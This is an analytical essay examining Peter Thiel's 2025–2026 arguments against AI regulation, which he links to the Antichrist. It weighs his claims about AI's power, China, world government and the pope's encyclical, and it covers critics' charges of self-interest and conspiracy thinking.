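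Thiel's main reason is that he doubts the world is short of intelligence. He told Douthat that Silicon Valley is fixated on IQ, but that things have been stuck despite plenty of smart people. He suggested that society may not tolerate the odd ones who try crazy experiments, in which case a smart but conformist machine would not help much. He also described a conversation with Musk, who predicted a billion humanoid robots in the United States within ten years. Thiel answered that Musk could then stop worrying about the budget deficit, because growth would take care of it, but Musk kept worrying. Thiel suspected that Musk either hadn't thought the prediction through or didn't expect the robots to change the economy that much.

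In December 2025, Thiel again said in The Spectator's *I've been allergic to AI for a long time* that AI was not big enough to fix the deficit. He expected it to replace human work more than assist it, which would make it feel "zero sum" to many people. But if there is no other source of growth, he said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it."

The case for limiting AI and the harm from delaying it both depend on this estimate of its power. If AI matters about as much as the internet, it probably won't kill everyone, and drastic limits on it are hard to justify, but delaying it would not doom civilisation either. An AI powerful enough to rescue a stagnant civilisation is more likely to be able to endanger one.

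Thiel can avoid the contradiction by saying that AI is modest but that there are no alternatives. The obvious remedy would then be to develop some. He told The Spectator that new cures and new kinds of nuclear power would require some deregulation of the agencies that oversee medicines and reactors. A government could do that while restricting the most dangerous AI systems. This policy would address both his fear of stagnation and safety advocates' fear of AI, and nothing in his argument rules it out.

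The estimate also looks less accurate now. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems in their subject, though they objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. This doesn't refute Thiel's thesis about the economy, which was always mainly about the physical world, but he can no longer argue that AI is safe because it cannot do very much. According to a hostile report by VisuNews, Thiel told his Nashville audience on 12 October that people like Yudkowsky had stopped the development of AI and of exotic financial instruments. But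 nobody has stopped AI, which had one of its fastest years of development.

One source suggests that Thiel's view has shifted. *Peter Thiel*, a profile on an archive of executives' interviews, covers his September 2026 conversation with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. It reports that Thiel had changed his mind "to some extent" about stagnation and now saw a debate over whether AI was advancing too quickly. The profile's summary is partly AI-written, so its wording may be unreliable. If it is accurate, Thiel has weakened a premise of his own case. But in the reported passages of the Nashville lectures, which began that same month, he is as harsh on regulation as before.

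### Tyranny by way of AI

If AI becomes very powerful, whoever controls it may be able to dominate everyone else without any help from regulators. Thiel has conceded part of this. When an audience member asked him which forces might stop AI, he questioned the assumption that AI was the only technology that mattered. He said that if everything depends on the next generation of language models, the future belongs to a small number of players, a prospect he found "uncomfortably centralizing". In the Spectator interview he worried that a few companies might capture most of the gains.

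Thiel has made a similar concession about China. Robinson once suggested that Thiel tended to dismiss the idea that AI would change things there. Thiel replied that people exaggerated, but agreed that computers could bring "more powerful Leninist controls". He said a state could let farmers sell their cabbages in the market and still use face recognition to track everyone everywhere, and he feared that such a hybrid might last longer than we would like.

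The world could lose its freedom to an authority that controls AI development, or to a company or government that uses AI to control people. Thiel connects only the first with the Antichrist, seemingly because he doesn't expect AI to be powerful enough for the second. His argument therefore depends on the same doubtful estimate of how powerful AI will be. Someone who expects very powerful AI could share his hatred of unchecked power and still want limits, because they might stop one company or army from getting too far ahead.

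### What people proposed in 2026

Most of the proposals before American lawmakers look nothing like a world state. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (December 2026). None of the three has passed. Each would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so states would keep some of the power to regulate AI.

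*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, is closer to what worries Thiel because it involves more than one country. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such an effort is a form of global governance in the broad sense, as any arms treaty is, but the employees didn't ask for a body that rules over states.

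Thiel has an answer to the point about national laws. He told Douthat that the US Food and Drug Administration in effect regulates medicines for the whole world, because other countries defer to it. He said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for reactors, and that nobody can design a small modular reactor and simply build it in Argentina, because people would not trust the Argentine regulators. An American AI agency could acquire the same reach without a treaty. Uniting Now (2026) reports that in Nashville he imagined something like this, with a future Democratic president using regulation to enforce a one-world government. Uniting Now is an anonymous newsletter describing leaked recordings, and its account may make him sound more definite than he was.

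Deference to American regulators explains how a country could end up following rules it never voted for. But it is far from an inescapable world government, because a country that defers can stop doing so, and China is very unlikely to defer at all.

### The pope and the Chinese Communists

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. This formal letter of church teaching is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Common Dreams says it calls for strict regulation of AI, which Leo thinks increases the "risk of dehumanization".

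Commentators disagreed about whether the pope was for or against concentrated power. *Babel Bots*, a conservative podcast from The American Mind, noted that Leo warned against the perils of Babel and asked whether he had a good alternative or only "managerial, transnational solutions". *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026), a podcast from the legal-affairs site Lawfare, asked whether the encyclical was directed against centralised power rather than technology. Both readings could be right, since Leo could object to the power of a few companies and still want international rules to restrain them.

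Thiel also attacked the encyclical on different grounds on 30 June, when he appeared with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. Reporters could take notes at the session, but nobody could record it. According to *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, Walters's (2026) report for CNN, he accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". According to the National Catholic Reporter, he argued that the encyclical might influence American policymakers but China's leaders would probably ignore it, so it would slow only the American side of the race, and Leo was therefore "working for the Chinese Communists". The audience laughed, as Thiel may have intended, but many people seriously make the same argument about one-sided restraint.

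Three Catholic scholars answered him in the National Catholic Reporter. Faggioli saw a wartime mentality in which anyone who is not working with us is working for the enemy. David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, thought Thiel simply resented anyone who set limits on what he wanted. Gibson also said, wrongly, that the Chinese were ahead in the AI race; the strongest models of 2026 are American. Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University said that criticism of the pope should start from a reasonable assessment of what he had done, and that Thiel seemed more interested in provoking people than in engaging with them. He also thought Thiel was scapegoating the left in a way that made things easier for right-wing authoritarians.

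These replies are mostly about Thiel's attitude and don't address what America should do if it slows down and China does not. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *JD Vance's puppet master having a very normal one* (2026) quotes a passage from the CNN report that offers a better answer. In it, Thiel complains that Leo had pushed for stronger *international* oversight of AI. Oversight that covered China would not slow only America.

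Less than three weeks later, on 17 July, President Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai with a speech in favour of global AI governance. Faggioli, who reports the speech, says that influential Catholic observers disagree about whether China is sincere. Their disagreement is reasonable, because a government that hoped to see American companies slow down might well give such a speech, and praising global governance is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. But Washington can test China's sincerity by proposing limits that each side could verify.

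Thiel's two objections to limits on AI, that they help China and that they lead to world government, therefore do not fit together easily. A rule that binds only American companies may help China, but it creates no world government. Binding everyone may require a powerful authority, but the rule would then no longer favour China. China would still benefit from a global rule that only Americans obeyed, but an authority that could not restrain Beijing would be too weak to govern the world.

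Thiel could present the two objections as a dilemma: every limit is either one-sided or tyrannical. Arms control suggests that there are options in between. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences without giving up their independence, and thirty years later the United States left the treaty. Thiel could fairly reply that missile sites are easier to count than computer programs. Large data centres are visible, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power, so a limit that begins with the biggest facilities might have to cover smaller ones each year. That is the best argument for his slippery slope, and a treaty would need to address it.

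The two fears can also come true in turn, if America slows down and China wins the AI race, then imposes its own world state. This scenario is coherent, but it requires AI to be powerful enough to let the first country to develop it rule the world. If AI were only as significant as the internet of the late 1990s, a country that came second would lose a good deal of money but remain free.

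## The charges of self-interest and conspiracy thinking

Many of Thiel's critics focus more on him than on his claims about treaties and China, which anyone can check whatever they think of him. They suspect his theology protects his investments, and some say he reasons like a conspiracy theorist. The most awkward charge for him is that his own companies fit his description of the Antichrist's system better than any regulator does.

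### His investments

Lichtenberg made the fullest charge of self-interest against Thiel in July 2026. He pointed out that Thiel has opposed the regulatory state for thirty years on political and economic grounds, and that his theology now condemns much the same things: the European Union's AI Act, the Paris climate agreement, and demands for outside audits of AI companies. He called Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Lichtenberg doesn't accuse Thiel of faking his beliefs, but says that, sincere or not, they give his old political commitments "a cosmic mandate".

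The likeness is close partly because Lichtenberg read AI regulation into Thiel's second essay. The third San Francisco lecture is better evidence. According to Reason, Thiel complained in it that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money" and that American citizens cannot escape global taxation. He linked this to the mark of the beast in Revelation 13, without which nobody can buy or sell. Thiel, a billionaire, would pay less tax without the tax treaties he counts among the signs of the end.

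Thiel has large business interests in surveillance and AI. Fortune (2026) describes him as Palantir's chairman and reports that, in the month he lectured in Rome, Italian lawmakers demanded more openness about their government's dealings with the company. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, has backed Palantir, the rocket company SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril, which Fortune (2024) lists among the start-ups working most closely with the US Department of Defense. Briefly's *The gospel according to Peter Thiel*, a news summary, names OpenAI as another of the firm's investments.

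Thiel's investment in Anthropic complicates the charge of self-interest. In February 2026, Anthropic named his firm, Founders Fund, as a co-leader of its $30 billion funding round. The firm thus has money in a laboratory whose chief executive wants the industry to slow down. Yet Thiel attacked Anthropic at Aspen in June, in the same session as his remark about the pope. Kew (2026) reported in *Billionaire Tech Mogul Peter Thiel Warns Woke AI Company Anthropic Could Rig*, for the right-wing site Gateway Pundit, that he called it a "woke liberal company" that was "winning the AI race" and could "rig the elections in 2028". He thought it could "completely outwit" any attempt by Musk to counter it through the social network X.

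Neither of the two accounts of these remarks is a strong source. The second, *Peter Thiel Called the Pope a Communist*, from developia's personal newsletter, repeats the first two phrases and notes that Thiel offered no proof and that the audience laughed. If the quotations are right, Thiel told a room full of wealthy people that one of his own firm's investments might steal an election, which would be a strange thing to say if he were only protecting his portfolio.

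### What a motive can show

Thiel's interests are a good reason to check his claims, especially those his listeners have to take on trust, but those interests cannot prove him wrong. Whether fear of AI leads to a world state depends on what governments do with that fear, not on whether Thiel gains from the argument.

Thiel also has conflicting interests. An investor in AI companies has a reason to exaggerate how important AI is, but Thiel has usually played it down. Lichtenberg assumes that Palantir depends on light regulation. That may be true of rules about surveillance, but strict enforcement of AI limits could bring Palantir new contracts, because it sells data analysis to governments and a government that wanted to track every large computer would need a lot of it.

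Tuddenham observes that Thiel's hard line sets him apart from the people building the technology. If a financial stake in AI determined what someone thought about limits on it, Amodei, Altman and Musk would agree with him. A cynic can find a selfish motive for them too, since big companies can often afford rules that ruin their smaller rivals. Safety researchers have salaries and donors, and would lose some of both if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Pointing out one person's interest does little to settle the dispute, because everyone in it has something to gain.

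Thiel does not seem to have answered Lichtenberg. The closest he has come is a defence of Palantir at Aspen. Kew reports that he denied the company belonged to a "deep state", called its leaders "loyal-dissident-type people" and said that neither he nor its chief executive, Alex Karp, held a security clearance. These remarks do not address whether his business affects his theology.

### The likeness to "New World Order" theories

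For decades some American evangelicals have taught that the Antichrist will control all buying and selling through a worldwide tracking system. In the conspiracy-theory version of this teaching, usually called the New World Order, international cooperation is a cover for people deliberately building his government. A writer for VisuNews who attended the Nashville lectures recognised the story on 12 October. Thiel held out a fistful of cash and asked whether anyone wanted it, since money has only the value people see in it, and he gave it to someone who did. He meant that people need the freedom to give cash to anyone for any reason, and that the Antichrist would take this freedom away.

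The philosopher Aaron Rabinowitz had made a similar comparison a year earlier in The Skeptic's *Why billionaire Peter Thiel is suddenly talking about the antichrist*. He thinks Thiel repeats the anti-globalist fears of the radio host Alex Jones, and that people treat them with respect because Thiel has better references. Rabinowitz summarizes these fears as the worry that powerful people will destroy freedom while trying to improve the world. But the worry, as he describes it, doesn't require a conspiracy. People with good intentions often do harm, as many economists and historians with no interest in prophecy have said.

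A conspiracy needs people who secretly plan something together. Lichtenberg reads the legionnaires as unwitting, and they aren't secretive either. Yudkowsky published his proposal for a worldwide ban in Time, and Bostrom published his case for global governance under his own name. Thiel's central claim about AI is therefore about unintended consequences, which makes it a different kind of claim from the New World Order conspiracy theory, though it may still be wrong.

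Some of what Thiel says alongside this claim is closer to a conspiracy theory. He believes that Bacon hid the Antichrist in *New Atlantis*, and that Pope Benedict kept a suspicion about the Antichrist half hidden for decades. He told the San Francisco audience that the State Department had been full of communists during the Cold War. He also said that effective altruism has "brainwashed" AI workers, which treats a conclusion they reached as something done to them. His suggestion about Anthropic and the 2028 election would be a conspiracy theory in the ordinary sense if he meant it seriously, but he seems to have been describing what the company could do, not a plan he had discovered.

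### References in place of evidence

The VisuNews writer also criticizes how Thiel argues. On 12 October Thiel moved quickly from Benedict's writings to religious art and then to Alexander the Great. The writer calls the effect *megethos*, Greek for "magnitude", a term borrowed from a colleague, Jenny Rice. It means that so much material arrives so fast that it feels like overwhelming proof. When the writer tried to separate Thiel's claims from the evidence for them, the writer found the evidence insufficient every time.

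This critic is hostile and calls Thiel a crank, but the complaint is easy to check against Thiel's published work. *Watchmen* and *One Piece* show how a world government might arise and what life under it might be like. Neither gives any reason to think such a government is more likely, because both are fiction. Thiel uses fiction partly to ask how the Antichrist could take power, and a novel can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered. He still needs support from outside the novel to show that the possibility is a real danger.

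*Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026), a Baptist News Global account of Thiel's Nashville lectures, says that guards even confiscated Bibles on the first night. The audience therefore could not check Thiel's claim that Paul gives the Antichrist a slogan in 1 Thessalonians until afterwards.

Lonsdale defends the method by citing Immanuel Kant's remark that "intuitions without concepts are blind" and comparing thinking about the end of the world to learning a complicated game. A beginner needs some model of how to win, even a poor one, and improves it by playing. On this view, the Antichrist is a model for thinking about how a state that promised total safety might arise, and readers can find it useful without believing in a beast with ten horns.

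Lonsdale is hardly neutral. He founded Palantir with Thiel, has known him for almost twenty-five years, and calls the University of Austin, where Thiel gave some of the talks, "our" university. Anyone who discounts Thiel's views because of Palantir should discount Lonsdale's for the same reason. His argument still deserves an answer, but its comparison with a game player is weak. A player improves because bad moves lose games, and the player finds out within the hour. Lonsdale also cites Thiel's early bets on Facebook, SpaceX and Donald Trump as a reason to listen to him, but those bets also had results that could be checked. To improve a model of the Antichrist in the same way, Thiel would have to say what would show that it was wrong.

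### What could count against the claim

Thiel's theory fits too many outcomes. He expects the Antichrist to warn of disaster and to use the slogan "peace and safety", so the theory fits both people who warn of disaster and people who promise safety. It also fits people who ignore the subject, since Thiel says in his second essay that earlier Christians would usually have taken today's lack of interest in the Antichrist as "a clear sign of his impending arrival". He may have meant this partly as a joke, but he names no sign in the essay that would suggest the Antichrist was not coming.

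The history of nuclear weapons ought to be a good test of Thiel's claim that a world dictator would take power through constant talk of Armageddon. People have talked about Armageddon almost constantly since 1945, and this has produced treaties, inspectors and a large peace movement, but no world state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and has not gone on to govern anything else. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and then built a bomb. This is strong evidence that fear of a technology can last for generations without leading to a government that nobody can leave.

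Thiel thinks no world state arose during the Cold War because anti-communism acted as the katechon, the force that holds back the Antichrist. He may be right, but if a world state would have confirmed his theory, and its absence shows that something held it back, then nothing that happened after 1945 could have counted against him. Conspiracy theories are shielded from evidence in much the same way, although his theory has no secret plotters. He also fears that the Antichrist's system will arise at some point this century, a period so long that nobody who heard him in Nashville is likely to be able to prove him wrong.

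Thiel could easily make his claim testable by predicting, for example, that any international body set up to limit AI will gain powers over other matters within twenty years, or that no country will be able to withdraw from it. If governments created such a body and it stayed small, he would have been wrong, but his critics would have been wrong if it began to demand access to private messages.

### Naming the Antichrist

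Americans have long identified the Antichrist, usually among their political enemies. The New Republic draws on *Naming the Antichrist* (1995) by the historian Robert Fuller, who thinks Americans are especially prone to this because they see their country as uniquely blessed by God. Suspects have included Native Americans, Saddam Hussein and barcodes. The habit is much older than the United States. In *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Jay Michaelson mentions the emperor Frederick II, Peter the Great and Mussolini, and notes that Martin Luther called the papacy itself the Antichrist. He concludes that the Antichrist "has always functioned as a theological category for one's political opponents".

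So many wrong identifications are a good reason to distrust the next one. Such accusations also affect how people argue. Fuller told The New Republic that once people describe their adversaries in cosmic terms, "there's going to be no compromise". Lichtenberg makes the same complaint about the AI debate, arguing that if the people who want rules are called legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular rule in good faith.

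Thiel's version is milder than Fuller's examples, because someone can still reason with a helper who is merely mistaken. He has also said that the fears of AI have some truth in them. But he could make his whole political argument without the label. Saying that these proposals could help a tyrant would give legislators everything they need to consider. Calling the people behind them legionnaires adds no evidence, and it invites listeners to judge a proposal by whom it supposedly serves.

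Thiel ought to see the danger of scapegoating better than most people, since his teacher Girard long studied how communities unite by turning on a scapegoat. The New Republic quotes a 2024 talk at Stanford in which Thiel described a quarrelling village that reunites by accusing a random elderly woman of witchcraft. He added that this doesn't really work "if you're self-aware". The New Republic finds it unclear whether the mechanism horrifies or impresses him. Unlike the woman in his example, Yudkowsky and Thunberg do campaign for the things he opposes, but he blames a few well-known people like them for a stagnation that he dates to around 1970, before either of them was born.

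Thiel's critics sometimes compare him to the Antichrist in turn. The New Republic says in one article that Thiel's checklist for the Antichrist describes Thiel himself, then later in the same article warns readers not to fall into "the Antichrist name-calling trap".

### The charge turned against Palantir

Douthat turned Thiel's charge back on him in their June 2025 interview. He reminded Thiel of his investments in AI, military technology and surveillance, and suggested that if the Antichrist came to power by exploiting fear of technology, he "would maybe be using the tools that you are building". The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, a commentary that accuses Douthat of asking soft questions, concedes that this one came close to the mark.

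Thiel replied that there were various scenarios and that he obviously didn't think he was helping the Antichrist, and Douthat said he didn't think so either. Thiel then returned to his account of stagnation, in which the world has already submitted to fifty years of "peace and safetyism", and went on to discuss the global reach of the Food and Drug Administration. He had denied any intention to help, but Douthat had asked what somebody else might do with the tools, and by Thiel's own theory people who help the Antichrist usually don't intend to.

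Other critics have made the charge more forcefully. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* lists some of Palantir's public contracts, which include helping American immigration authorities to profile migrants and the Israeli army to select targets. Smiley thinks Thiel made himself "a top candidate" in Nashville, because he has wealth, influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Michaelson quotes a 2004 article in which Thiel called for "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services" as the way to a global American peace, a proposal that seems similar to those he criticizes in Bostrom's work.

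Thiel's own argument makes Palantir relevant, since he says that a world authority would have to monitor every keystroke to stop dangerous AI. It could not do that with rules alone. It would need software that combines huge amounts of data about what people do, which is the kind of software Palantir sells. Palantir is a contractor whose customers can cancel, not a world government. But the danger Thiel describes requires both an authority with worldwide power and the means to watch everyone, and his lectures concentrate on the people who might argue for the authority.

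Michaelson finds this consistent with Carl Schmitt's understanding of the katechon, the restrainer of the Antichrist: "to fight the Antichrist, one must become a bit like him." Thiel accepts that this is risky, and thinks the United States could turn from the restrainer into the Antichrist. Lonsdale calls this one of his "deepest and most unsettling points", adding that empires have often begun by defending pluralism and ended by devouring the earth. If a country with elections and courts can change in this way, so can a company that supplies it. Thiel has not said how anyone would notice the change in time.

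Thiel's attack on Anthropic raises the same problem. If a private company with the best AI could decide an election, somebody outside the company has to be able to stop it from doing so.

The friendliest reading of the lectures comes from Reason, a libertarian magazine whose reviewer found them "surprisingly libertarian". Thiel introduced himself in San Francisco as a "humble classical liberal" whose only departure from that creed was his fears about the Antichrist. The reviewer compares his argument with Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which described how governments grow in emergencies. On this reading, Thiel is warning about state power in general, including the surveillance of bank accounts as well as a ban on AI. He is also wary of Catholic thinkers on the right who want the state to enforce religious duties.

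According to the same review, Thiel departs from the libertarian view. He mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and preferred the anti-communism of the Cold War, when "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". He praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s for being "sort of this rogue thing" beyond the State Department's control. In that example, he approved of frightened people letting a secret agency escape ordinary checks because the alternative seemed worse, yet he accuses AI-safety advocates of preparing the same arrangement on a larger scale.
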